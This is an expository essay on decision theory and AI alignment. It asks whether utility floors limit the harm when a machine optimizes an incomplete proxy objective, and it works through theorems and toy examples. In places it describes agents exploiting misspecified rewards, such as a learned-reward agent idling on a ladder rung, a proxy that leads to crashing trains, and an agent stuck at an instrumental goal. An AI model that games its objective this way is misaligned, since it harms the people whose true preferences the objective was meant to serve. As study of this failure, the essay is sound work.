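# Bounded utility and the worst-case loss from optimizing an incomplete objective

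## Incomplete objectives, utility scales and what it means for a loss to be bounded

An incomplete objective is a goal for an AI system that depends on some of the things people care about and ignores the rest. AI safety researchers also call it a proxy, because it stands in for a fuller goal that nobody has written down. In decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, utility is bounded when there is a limit to how good or how bad an outcome can be. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a machine that keeps optimizing an incomplete objective eventually pushes people's utility below any given level. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, that conclusion cannot hold as stated, and the worst-case loss is finite, though it may still be terrible.

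Without some formal concepts, most of them older than AI, it is hard to judge whether such a limit exists and whether it should matter to anyone deciding what to build.

### Attributes, true utility and the proxy

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Aristotle uses the fable in *Politics* to illustrate that a man can be rich and still die of hunger. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also start with Midas, whose story fits their model closely.

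An attribute is a feature of the world that people care about, expressed as a number where more is better. Midas has two, gold and food. A state of the world is a list of the levels of all the attributes, and true utility is a function that gives each state a number for how good it is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that true utility is continuous, so that tiny changes in the attributes make only tiny changes in utility, and that it rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Midas's wish is the proxy, which depends only on gold, so it ranks two states with the same amount of gold equally, however much food each has.

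The omission does harm because the model constrains which states are feasible, so that past some point, more of one attribute means less of another. An optimizer that gets credit for gold and none for food then has no reason to keep any food it could convert into gold. An Alignment Forum post, *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, describes the general pattern. When a system optimizes a function of n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. The post cautions that this is not immediately obvious. It is likely when the system drives the k variables to unusual levels, but less clearly so when they only have to reach plausible ones.

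An attribute minimum is different from a utility floor. The attribute minimum is the lowest level an attribute can physically reach, which for food is zero. The utility floor is the greatest number that true utility never falls below. Suppose Midas's true utility were the logarithm of his food plus the logarithm of his gold. His food cannot go below zero, but as it approaches zero his utility falls without limit, so there is an attribute minimum but no utility floor. If true utility instead has a finite value when every attribute is at its minimum, that value is the floor, because every other state has more of at least one attribute and less of none. Whether utility has a floor therefore depends on how it behaves near the physical limits of the attributes, as well as on the limits themselves.

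Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the optimization eventually leaves the person "arbitrarily worse off", meaning that for any level of utility, however low, the person's utility will at some point fall below it. This is a claim about numbers on a utility scale, so its significance depends on what those numbers represent.

### What a utility number means

Midas ranks three outcomes from worst to best: starving among his gold, living as he did before the wish, and having both the gold and food he can eat. If we know only this ranking, we can assign the outcomes utilities of 0, 1 and 2, or of minus a million, 1 and 2. Both sets of numbers give the right order, which is the only information they carry. Decision theorists call such a utility function ordinal.

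Ordinal numbers are no use for judging gambles, because they record only the order of a person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example in which one even-chance gamble has outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another has outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order, and the averages become 3 and 5, so the second gamble now looks better even though the person's preferences haven't changed.

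To rank gambles consistently we need numbers that also carry the distances between outcomes. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed to get those distances from choices among lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Offer Midas his old life for certain, or else a lottery between gold with dinner and starvation. Vary the odds until he does not care which he gets. Suppose that happens when the lottery gives him a 3/4 chance of the good outcome. If starvation has utility 0 and gold with dinner has utility 1, his old life has utility 3/4, because that is the lottery's expected utility:

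3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

The expected utility of a lottery is the sum, over its outcomes, of probability times utility. Expected utility theory is the view that one should prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility. A utility function used this way has to do more than rank outcomes, and is called cardinal.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends of the scale was arbitrary. We could instead have given starvation 1 and gold with dinner 5, which would put Midas's old life, three quarters of the way up, at 4. This multiplies the old numbers by 4 and adds 1. Every permitted rescaling has the form u′ = a·u + b, where a > 0, and changes the numbers without changing what they measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to converting Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32.

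A loss of 1,000 therefore means nothing on its own, because multiplying the scale by a thousand turns a loss of 1 into a loss of 1,000 without changing any preference. Utility also has no absolute level. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same preferences could belong to someone whose options range from living hell to a dream come true or to someone whose options range from bad to quite bad.

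Some statements about utility stay true under every permitted rescaling. One is that utility is bounded below, which means that it never falls below some number m. If u is never less than m, then a·u + b is never less than a·m + b, so the rescaled function also has a lower limit, though at a different number. If u has no lower limit, neither does any permitted rescaling of it. Absolute zero, for example, is −273.15 on the Celsius scale and −459.67 on the Fahrenheit scale, but it is the lowest temperature on both. The same holds for being bounded above, which means that utility never exceeds some number. Ratios of differences also stay the same. The fall from Midas's old life to starvation is three times the climb from his old life to gold with dinner, whether we compute it as 3/4 against 1/4 or as 3 against 1.

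### Why "arbitrarily bad" is a claim about gambles

Suppose no choice ever involved risk, and people only picked among outcomes they were certain to get. Then it would make no difference whether utility had a floor. Take any utility function u, as unbounded as you like, and replace it with

v = u / (1 + |u|).

Whatever the value of u, v lies between −1 and 1. A utility of −9 becomes −0.9, −999 becomes −0.999, and minus a million becomes roughly −0.999999. Since v rises whenever u rises, both functions rank outcomes the same way, and someone who maximizes v over sure outcomes makes the same choices as someone who maximizes u. The ranking alone therefore can't distinguish u, whose losses are unbounded, from v, whose losses are at most 1.

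The two utility functions can rank gambles differently. Suppose today has utility 0, and consider a lottery with a 99% chance of an outcome with utility 1 and a 1% chance of an outcome with utility −999. Under u, the lottery's expected utility is 0.99 − 9.99 = −9, so one should turn it down. After the squeeze, the good outcome has utility 0.5 and the bad one −0.999, so the expected utility is 0.495 − 0.00999, or about 0.485, and one should take it. The squeeze is not a permitted rescaling once risk is present, because it makes a cautious person bolder.

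Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define their utility function as a representation of the human's preference over states of the world, and their theorem is about the states a machine passes through, without lotteries over those states. If the function captured only that preference, whether utility could become "arbitrarily low" would depend only on the numbers chosen. For the phrase to have the alarming meaning readers give it, the function must be cardinal, and the claim is then about which risks are worth running.

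One might object that Midas can compare distances directly, judging without any lottery that the drop to starvation is bigger than the climb to riches. Franz Alt built a cardinal scale without lotteries in 1936. Philosophers also disagree about whether utility is a real quantity, such as strength of desire or perceived goodness, or only a convenient way to represent preferences. Someone who holds the first view can insist that badness itself has no limit, regardless of any gambles. That seems coherent, but it makes no difference to choices among sure outcomes, and it affects choices under risk only with the further premise that one ought to weigh that quantity by its probability. Anyone deciding whether to build or release a powerful system is choosing under risk, so for the belief to matter there, it would have to affect how they choose among gambles.

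### The break-even rule

To relate the size of the worst case to the risk worth taking, we can set the utility of today at 0 and that of the best outcome at 1. This fixes the zero and the unit, the only two arbitrary choices in a utility scale, so preferences determine the utility of the worst outcome, which we call −L. L is then the ratio of the loss in moving from today to the worst outcome to the gain in moving from today to the best.

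A gamble leads to the worst outcome with probability p and to the best with probability 1 − p. Its expected utility is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − p(1 + L).

Today, kept for certain, has utility 0. The gamble beats it only if 1 − p(1 + L) is greater than zero, which is to say only if

p < 1 / (1 + L).

With L = 9 the threshold is 1/10, so a gamble with an 8% chance of the worst outcome is worth taking and one with a 12% chance is not. At exactly 10%, the expected gain and the expected loss are both 0.9. With L = 999 the threshold is 1/1,000. Conversely, if p is the largest chance of the worst outcome that someone would accept for the sake of the best, then L = (1 − p)/p. Midas, who was indifferent at a 1/4 chance of starving, has an L of 3. Someone who would accept at most a one in a million chance has an L of 999,999. This is probably the most useful way to think about L, because few people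 can say how bad the worst case is in units of the best, but they can at least argue about how large a chance of it they would accept.

If utility has no floor, then for any positive probability p, however small, some outcome has utility below −(1 − p)/p. A gamble with probability p of that outcome is worse than today, even if the rest of the probability goes to the best possible outcome. For p of one in a billion, any outcome with utility below −999,999,999 is bad enough.

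The order of the words in that last sentence matters, because each outcome still has a finite utility, and for each there is a chance small enough to accept, as the continuity axiom of expected utility theory requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an outcome of infinite disutility from utilities that are all finite but have no limit. The theorem involves only the second case. If utility never falls below −L, then any gamble with less than a 1/(1 + L) chance of going wrong, and the best outcome otherwise, is better than today, whatever going wrong would involve. If utility has no floor, no single threshold works for all outcomes, and the acceptable chance of each depends on how bad it would be.

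The derivation assumed that there is a best outcome, so that utility is bounded above. This is separate from assuming a lower bound, since utility can have either bound, both or neither. If losing lowers utility by 1 and winning raises it by G, the gamble is worth taking when the chance of winning exceeds 1/(1 + G). Without an upper bound on utility, any nonzero chance of winning is enough if the prize is large enough. Someone who accepts an upper bound but no lower bound holds an asymmetric bound, and the largest risk that person would tolerate approaches zero as the possible loss grows.

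Utility can have a floor that no outcome reaches. Let x be the amount of some harm, and let utility be −L·x/(1 + x). The loss is half of L at x = 1, 90% of L at x = 9, and 99% at x = 99. As x grows, utility approaches the floor of −L but never reaches it. There is no worst outcome, because more harm is always worse, but each additional unit of harm lowers utility by less than the one before. The break-even rule barely changes. If some outcome reaches the floor, a chance of exactly 1/(1 + L) of that outcome makes the gamble break even, but if utility only approaches the floor, the same chance of any possible outcome leaves the gamble at least slightly favorable.

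The difference between reaching a floor and only approaching it matters more for the theorem. If some outcome reaches the floor, no other outcome is worse, and no renumbering that preserves the ranking can make utility unbounded below. If utility only approaches the floor, the ranking alone doesn't reveal it, and the floor affects only preferences between gambles. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, utility rises with every attribute, so a state can be at the floor only if every attribute is at its minimum. If even one attribute could fall without limit, utility could at most approach a floor.

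Four questions remain, and they have to be answered in order. The first is whether the theorem applies, so that optimizing an incomplete objective would drive true utility below every level if utility had no lower bound. If the theorem applies, the second is whether there is a lower bound. If there is one, the third is where it lies, which matters because an L of 9 and an L of 999 differ a hundredfold in the risk they allow. The fourth is whether knowing L, or a range for it, changes what anyone should choose.

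## When optimizing an incomplete objective costs more than any fixed amount

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two theorems about a machine that optimizes an incomplete objective. One describes where the neglected attributes end up. The other, which gives the "arbitrarily worse off" conclusion, also requires a condition on how people value trade-offs and a neglected attribute that can fall far enough.

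### The model

The state of a world with n attributes is s = (s1, ..., sn), and b_i is the minimum of attribute i. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is the constraint function. Both C and true utility, U, are continuous and increase with every attribute. Increasing any attribute therefore uses resources, and reducing any attribute slightly frees resources for any other.

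The person in the model can change the world only through a machine. The person picks J of the n attributes, where J is less than n, and gives the machine a proxy that depends only on those J. The rest are the unmentioned attributes.

The machine moves the world from its current state along a continuous path of feasible states. In the long run, the proxy must approach its highest feasible value, or grow without limit if there is no highest value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the machine, so their theorems cover both careful and clumsy optimizers, provided they never stop early.

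The assumption that C rises with every attribute is stronger than it looks, because it limits the model to attributes that compete with the proxy for something, such as land, energy or people's attention. Suppose Midas cares about the sunsets over his palace, which use up nothing that could become gold. The optimizer would gain nothing by spoiling them, and the proofs below would not apply to them.

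### Where the unmentioned attributes end up

Theorem 1 concerns a path that converges, meaning the world settles toward some final state. In that state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum.

To see why, suppose the world settled in a state where Midas still had some food above the minimum. Taking away a little of that food lowers C, and because C is continuous, a small enough increase in gold then keeps the state feasible. The proxy increases with gold and doesn't depend on food, so it is higher in the new state. A machine that maximizes the proxy would therefore not have settled in the original state.

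Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this unsurprising and note that the final state may not be bad. If the minimum for food were a full larder, Midas would still have plenty to eat. The path may also never settle, for instance when there are enough resources for the proxy to rise forever.

### A two-attribute example

Suppose there are two attributes and the constraint is s1 + s2 ≤ 0, so that once resources are fully used, a unit of one costs a unit of the other. The world starts at (0, 0). The proxy is s1 alone, and s2 can fall to −b. True utility is

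U = −exp(−s1) − exp(−s2),

where exp(x) is e raised to the power x. Each term is close to zero when its attribute is high and hugely negative when its attribute is very low.

At the start, utility is −1 − 1 = −2. The highest feasible s1 is b, which requires s2 to be at −b, so utility ends at

−exp(−b) − exp(b).

This is about −148 for b = 5 and about −22,026 for b = 10. The loss from the starting point grows from 146 to 22,024, so letting s2 fall twice as far makes the loss about 150 times as large. Permitted rescalings can change the utilities but not this ratio.

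These numbers are easier to picture if s1 and s2 are the logarithms of Midas's gold and food, each measured as a multiple of what he has at the start. The constraint then requires gold times food to be at most 1, and utility is −1/gold − 1/food. With b = 5, his food can fall to 0.7% of its starting level, and with b = 10 to about 0.005%. So a very low minimum can be realistic. If an attribute can get arbitrarily close to zero, its logarithm has no minimum.

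U never exceeds zero, however much gold and food there is. But it has no lower bound, because exp(b) grows without limit as b increases.

### The general theorem

Theorem 2 extends the pattern to other utility functions, constraints and proxies. Optimization is "u-costly", for a given level of utility u, if true utility ends at or below u whenever the proxy converges to its highest feasible value, and repeatedly drops to u or below whenever the proxy only repeatedly returns near that value.

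The theorem requires the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u to be compact for every u. With finitely many attributes, a set is compact if it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. This set includes its boundary because U and C are continuous, so the condition amounts to the second requirement. However low u is, every state far enough out in any direction must either be infeasible or have utility below u. The set is defined without the attribute minimums, so they don't affect the condition.

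If the condition holds, then for every level u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy, and every attribute k that the proxy omits, there is a threshold B such that optimizing the proxy is u-costly whenever the minimum of k is below B.

The proof looks at how high the proxy can go while utility stays at u or better:

1. Fix u and the minimums of all attributes except k. Call a state acceptable if it satisfies C(s) ≤ 0, has utility of at least u, and respects those other minimums. If no state is acceptable, every feasible state is already worse than u and there is nothing left to prove.
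2. Otherwise the acceptable states form a compact set. A continuous function on a compact set always reaches a highest value, so some acceptable state, s*, has the highest proxy value of them all.
3. Starting from s*, lower k slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. If the minimum of k is low enough to permit this, the new state is feasible, and its proxy value is higher than at s*.
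4. The highest feasible proxy value is therefore above anything an acceptable state can offer. A machine that pushes the proxy toward its limit has to pass the value at s*, and any state with a higher proxy value than s* has utility below u.

In the two-attribute example with u = −100, s* is at about (4.605, −4.605). If s2 can fall below −4.605, optimization takes utility below −100. For u = −1,000,000, the threshold for s2 is about −13.8. Step 2 requires compactness because without it s* might not exist. A machine could then keep moving to acceptable states with higher proxy values forever, without utility falling below u.

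For any level of utility, there is a threshold low enough to guarantee that level or worse. But utility can't fall below every level in a single world with fixed minimums, because U in this model is finite even with every attribute at its minimum. If both attributes in the example have a minimum of −5, utility cannot go below about −297. So when Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the machine's states will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit", the limit has to be one in which some minimum also keeps getting lower.

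The outcome can therefore be arbitrarily bad only if an attribute missing from the objective can fall very far and the utility function has no lower bound. If the attribute can only fall a little, utility may stay well above the level we named.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical critique of the model, gives a case where the minimums come to the rescue. The attributes are happiness, x, and beauty, y, with true utility x + y and a proxy that counts only happiness. Neither attribute can fall below zero, and the constraint is

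2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Optimization ends near (4.25, 0), where utility is about 4.25. That is a loss for a world that started at (3, 3), with utility 6, but a slight gain for one that started at (2, 2), with utility 4. The compactness condition holds in both cases. If beauty could fall to −10, utility would end at about −5.7, far below either starting value. Whether the theorem is a reason to worry about a real system therefore depends on how far the neglected attributes can fall, which is an empirical question.

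### Diminishing returns as a sufficient condition

Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a more intuitive condition that guarantees it. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i),

which is roughly how much utility changes per unit of resources moved into or out of attribute i. By Proposition 1, the compactness condition holds if three things are true:

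- U and C are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute.
- Another unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed positive amount of resources.
- The sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute grows, and it tends to zero.

If the state moves far enough from its starting point in any direction, some attributes must fall to free resources for the others, because otherwise resource use would grow until the state became infeasible. The rising attributes add less and less utility per unit of resources, eventually almost nothing, while the falling ones lose at least as much per unit as they did at the start. The losses therefore come to exceed the gains, and utility falls below any level u.

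The exponential example meets all three conditions. The sensitivity of attribute i is exp(−s_i), which shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows, and each unit of either attribute uses one unit of resources.

These conditions also rule out a utility floor. If sensitivity never rises as an attribute grows, then each further unit lost does at least as much damage as the one before, and utility falls at least linearly. So anyone who defends the theorem by appealing to such diminishing returns has already assumed that there is no limit to how bad things can get. Diminishing returns to food are easy to believe in when food is plentiful, but claiming that the damage keeps growing at the same rate or faster, however bad things already are, is a much bigger commitment. The requirement of separate terms is also a substantive assumption, since gold is surely worth less to a starving man.

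Without diminishing returns, the guarantee can fail. Neth considers a constraint of x + y ≤ 5 and a true utility of x + 2y, with y as the proxy. Giving up a unit of x always allows another unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so the machine never makes a bad trade. Compactness fails because we can lower x and raise y forever along the line x + 2y = 4 and stay feasible. At x = −96 and y = 50, for instance, utility is still 4.

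If the proxy in this example were x instead, every trade would lower utility by 1, and the loss would grow without limit as the minimum of y decreased. A particular proxy can therefore cause unlimited loss without compactness, but compactness is needed to guarantee that every incomplete proxy does. This is consistent with the other half of Theorem 2, where Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that whenever compactness fails, they can construct a proxy and a path for the machine on which true utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

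### Changing what the machine does

The theorem applies when the proxy never changes and the machine is free to alter everything else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider what happens when either condition does not hold.

Suppose the machine keeps every unmentioned attribute at its current level. The person can then use true utility, with those attributes held fixed, as the proxy, and any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. In the two-attribute example, a machine that started at (−2, 0) would raise s1 to 0 and have to stop there, which would raise utility from about −8.4 to −2.

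Alternatively, the person can replace the proxy as the world changes. If the machine lowers an unmentioned attribute only to raise one that the proxy counts, then a proxy built from the J most sensitive attributes guarantees an improvement while the world stays close to its current state. The person has to issue a new proxy before the world moves too far from that state. If U and C have suitable curvature, the person can reach the best feasible state by also freezing the unmentioned attributes and repeatedly letting the machine trade between the most and the least sensitive ones.

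Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its sensitivity, and people use proxies because they can't do that. A less demanding strategy is to let the machine run and stop it when things get worse. This requires only a sense of whether true utility is rising or falling, though Neth notes that even this is hard to know when effects are delayed or other things are changing too.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

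A proxy can rise with every attribute people care about and still trade them off at the wrong rates. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such proxies in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They assume that the set of feasible states is bounded, so true utility is bounded too.

Their result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states from which no feasible change can raise one attribute without lowering another. For a given level u, some proxy of this kind drives expected true utility to u or below, as optimizing power grows without limit, if and only if some state on the frontier has utility of u or less. In one of their examples, a restaurant agent cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxy that rises with both still leads it to sacrifice satisfaction completely and serve as many meals as it can.

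Including every attribute in the proxy gives little protection if the proxy lacks diminishing returns. In the exponential example, let both attributes have a minimum of −5, and let the proxy be 2·s1 + s2. On the frontier s1 + s2 = 0, this proxy equals s1, so it is highest at (5, −5). Utility ends at −148, the same as when the proxy omitted s2. Weights of 1.01 and 1 give the same result, because trading s2 for s1 raises the proxy however little s2 is left.

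It does offer some protection, because optimizing such a proxy always ends on the frontier and so never reaches (−5, −5), where utility is −297. Cross and colleagues show that optimization can drive utility to its lowest feasible value only if the set of feasible states has an odd shape, which they call "possible, but not terribly natural". They also stress that they prove only that harmful proxies exist. Their model doesn't include the probabilities needed to determine how likely training is to produce one.

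*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a related example from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to collect reward over time. The proxy reward is correct except at an instrumental goal, a state that is useful only as a step toward the real goal. The proxy gives this state a twentieth of the reward for the real goal. After reaching the real goal, the machine must spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so the policy with the highest average proxy reward is to stay at the instrumental goal forever.

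### Harm without unbounded utility

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) write that it is still unclear whether earlier scenarios of catastrophe, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, are easy to avoid. Their own model has no attributes. True reward lies between −1 and 1, so it has a floor from the outset. They define a catastrophe as an expected reward below some safety threshold, which is no higher than what the best policy chosen in complete ignorance would achieve.

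Marklund and colleagues calculate that a proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about people's preferences for a very capable machine to stay above the threshold. p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable machine could bring about any one outcome it aimed for. D measures how far the threshold is above the reward that comes from optimizing an arbitrary objective. If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective earns about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is a manageable amount. They think the real requirement is far larger. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing a single outcome would take terabytes and that a contingency plan would contain perhaps millions or billions of outcomes.

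The proof assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of another. A second proof sorts outcomes into groups of equal value, but still treats the groups as independent. Independence seems a poor description of human preferences, since someone who objects to one famine will object to nearly all of them. Still, the definition of catastrophe doesn't require unbounded utility, which makes it easier to apply.

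Neth has a similar complaint about Theorem 2. If utility has a floor, the compactness condition fails. When u equals the floor, every state has utility of at least u, so the set that must be compact contains every state with C(s) ≤ 0, and that set is unbounded toward lower levels of every attribute. Neth finds the condition implausibly strict, because optimizing a proxy can surely go wrong even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

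Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, holds when some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today's. Midas, for example, has food, and no amount of gold he could get would make up for having none. By Theorem 1, if the machine's path converges, it ends in a state where the unmentioned attributes are at their minimums, so under Actual Balance the world ends up worse than it began.

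Actual Balance depends only on how states rank against today's state, so it still holds under any renumbering of utility that keeps the ranking, including one that gives utility a lower bound. Compactness is certain to hold only under the permitted rescalings. For attributes like food, Actual Balance is also much more plausible than the claim that utility can fall without limit. But it guarantees only that the final state is worse than today's, by an amount that could be anywhere from trivial to catastrophic.

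## How large the loss is when utility cannot fall below a floor

If utility has a floor, no machine can push it below every level, so Theorem 2 cannot hold as stated. But with one small change to the theorem's condition, the same proof shows that optimizing an incomplete objective can bring utility arbitrarily close to the floor.

### What survives of the theorem

If utility has a floor m, the compactness condition fails when u is m or lower, because the set then contains every state with C(s) ≤ 0.

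The proof, however, deals with one level at a time. It fixes u in its first step, and after that it needs only the set for that particular u to be compact. We can therefore weaken the condition from every u to every u above m, and get this result:

*Suppose the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact for every u above the floor. Then for every such u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy, and every attribute k that the proxy omits, there is a threshold B such that optimizing the proxy is u-costly whenever the minimum of k is below B.*

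Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not state this version, but it follows from the first half of their proof with no new steps. Since u can be as close to m as we like, utility can end as close to the floor as we like if some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The natural measure of the damage is now a share. If the world starts at utility u0 and ends at u, the share of the possible loss that people suffer is

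(u0 − u) / (u0 − m).

This is a ratio of differences, so no permitted rescaling changes it. For any share below 100%, the loss is guaranteed to be at least that large if the minimum is low enough.

The weaker condition also deals with one of Neth's complaints, that compactness rules out every utility function with a floor. The weaker condition depends only on how the utility function ranks states. If an unbounded utility function meets the original condition and we compress it into a finite range without changing the ranking, the compressed function meets the weaker condition.

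### The same example with a floor

The two-attribute example had the constraint s1 + s2 ≤ 0, a proxy of s1 alone, and utility −exp(−s1) − exp(−s2). To give it a floor, replace each utility value v by

v / (1 − v).

The new numbers rank states in the same order but never fall below −1. Like the squeeze used earlier to compare gambles, this change is not a permitted rescaling. Someone with these new utilities agrees about which states are better but is more willing to risk the very bad ones.

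The starting utility of −2 becomes −0.667, so at most 0.333 can be lost. If s2 is the logarithm of Midas's food, the outcome depends as follows on how far his food can fall:

| Minimum of s2 | Food left | Final utility, no floor | Final utility, floor of −1 | Share of possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 37% | −3.1 | −0.755 | 27% |
| −3 | 5% | −20.1 | −0.953 | 86% |
| −5 | 0.7% | −148 | −0.993 | 98% |
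| −10 | 0.005% | −22,026 | −0.99995 | 99.99% |

Moving the minimum from −5 to −10 makes the loss about 150 times as large without a floor. With the floor, the same change adds only two percentage points to a loss that is already nearly total, because once Midas has almost no food, having even less hardly matters.

Gold can't make up for this. In terms of gold and food themselves, the new utility is

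−(gold + food) / (gold × food + gold + food),

which approaches −1 as food approaches zero, however much gold there is. Losing one attribute completely is as bad as losing both.

### Why some floors are never approached

Now let true utility be

U = tanh(s1) + tanh(s2),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero at zero. Utility lies between −2 and 2 and starts at 0. The same machine with the same proxy drives the world to (b, −b). For b = 5, the first term rises to 0.9999 and the second falls to −0.9999, so utility ends at 0, exactly where it began. This happens for every b, because tanh(−b) = −tanh(b).

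The weaker condition fails here. Take u = −1, which is well above the floor. Every state on the line s1 + s2 = 0 is feasible and has utility 0, so all of them are acceptable, and the line is unbounded. The machine can keep trading s2 for s1 without lowering utility.

A floor on utility limits how large the loss can be, but the actual loss depends on how the attributes combine. In the first example, one very low attribute is enough to reduce utility to the floor. In the second, each attribute accounts for half of the utility range, and any loss from one is offset by an equal gain from the other.

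With more attributes, the loss depends on how many the proxy omits. Suppose utility is the sum of ten tanh terms, one for each attribute, and the attributes all start at 0 and must sum to at most 0. Let the proxy be the sum of some of these terms. If the attributes' minimum values are low enough, optimizing the proxy brings the included terms close to 1 and the omitted ones close to −1. A proxy with one attribute then takes utility from 0 to about −8, which is 80% of the possible loss. With three attributes the final utility is about −4, and with five it is about 0. With eight, people gain about 6, even though the two omitted terms end close to −1.

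This is probably a reasonable model of attributes that can replace one another, such as different kinds of entertainment, but it is a poor model of food. For a real objective, the number of missing attributes may matter less than whether any of them is essential.

### Losing everything a finite scale allows

An objective that omits nothing can also cause the worst possible result if it treats a useful step as a goal. As Van Roy (2025) points out in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, a chess player cares about protecting the queen only because it helps to win. A reward for chess can easily leave the queen out by giving 1 for winning and −1 for losing, but in most other settings it is harder to tell goals from useful steps.

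The proxy in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* contains this mistake and keeps a machine at an instrumental goal forever. The true reward is 0 in the ordinary state, −1 at the instrumental goal, and M at the real goal. At each step the machine chooses to move or stay. A move from the ordinary state reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε. A move from the instrumental goal always reaches the real goal, after which the machine returns to the ordinary state. Success is the long-run average true reward per step.

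Let M = 20 and ε = 1/15. A machine that always moves spends 15 steps on average in the ordinary state, then one at the stepping stone and one at the goal. Each cycle of 17 steps earns 20 − 1 = 19, so the average is

19/17 ≈ 1.12,

which is the best possible. The worst possible average is −1, which the machine gets by staying at the stepping stone forever.

Let x be the reward that the proxy wrongly gives the stepping stone. Staying there earns x per step, while completing the cycle earns an average of (x + 20)/17 per step, so staying is better under the proxy whenever x is above 1.25, a sixteenth of the reward for the goal. A machine that maximizes the proxy then stays at the stepping stone, and its true average reward is −1 instead of the attainable 1.12. It loses the whole attainable range and does worse than if it had never left the ordinary state.

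The error needed is also fairly small by the paper's own measure. The paper's proxy is a weighted mix of true reward and value, where a state's value reflects the rewards expected to follow it. With these numbers, a weight of about 13% on value is enough to produce the worst result. Any fixed weight on value, however small, produces it if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

Such a mixture can arise when a machine learns its reward from human choices. People tend to prefer behavior that is likely to lead to a good outcome, and a common learning method treats that preference as if it were about the immediate reward. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues used a learned reward to train an agent on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player has to cross a ladder to obtain a key. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

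The paper calls the outcome severe because nothing worse is possible in the model, but that doesn't show how large the loss is. If we treat the ordinary state as today, the worst result is 1 below it and the best is 1.12 above it, so L is only about 0.9. By the break-even rule, it would be worth running a machine with a 50% chance of the worst result if the best would otherwise follow.

Cross and colleagues find the same kind of total loss in models where true utility lies between 0 and 1. In one example, a machine controls two railway switches. People value letting both trains continue straight at 0.9, the two settings in which one train turns at 0.7 and 0.4, and the setting in which both turn and crash at 0. If the proxy matches these values for the first three settings but assigns 1 to the crash, the machine crashes the trains.

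If people already gave the straight setting a value of 1, the crash would only tie with it, so the proxy would have to get both settings wrong to guarantee a crash. More generally, Cross and colleagues show that when true utility takes at least three values, a proxy can guarantee the worst state only if it is wrong about every perfect state and at least one other state. An upper bound therefore gives some protection against a mistaken proxy when many states reach it.

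That protection disappears in Cross and colleagues' model of a continuous world, where the proxy may differ from true utility by more than a set tolerance only in a small fraction of states. No matter how small the tolerance and fraction are, optimizing some permitted proxy drives expected true utility to 0. Such a proxy can follow true utility almost everywhere but have a narrow spike at the worst state. They don't consider this proxy particularly natural.

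### Limits on the attributes themselves

Even if utility has no floor, a loss can be finite because the attributes can fall only so far.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content to users. The four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of their levels, and the squares of those levels can total at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

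Suppose no attribute can fall below 0, and the proxy is the sum of the two attributes it includes. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement quality are both √50, or about 7.07, and the other two attributes are at 0. Utility is then about 14.1. The best possible utility is 20, with all four attributes at 5. The outcome is therefore 71% as good as the best and well above the worst feasible utility of 0, even though the true utility function has no lower bound.

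Whether this counts as a loss depends on the state it is compared with. Neth distinguishes ideal proxy loss, the shortfall from the best feasible state, from actual proxy loss, the fall from the starting state. The ideal loss here is 5.9, so it would be worth giving up as much as 5.9 units of utility to optimize true utility instead. If the world started at (1, 1, 7, 7), with utility 16, the actual loss would be only 1.9.

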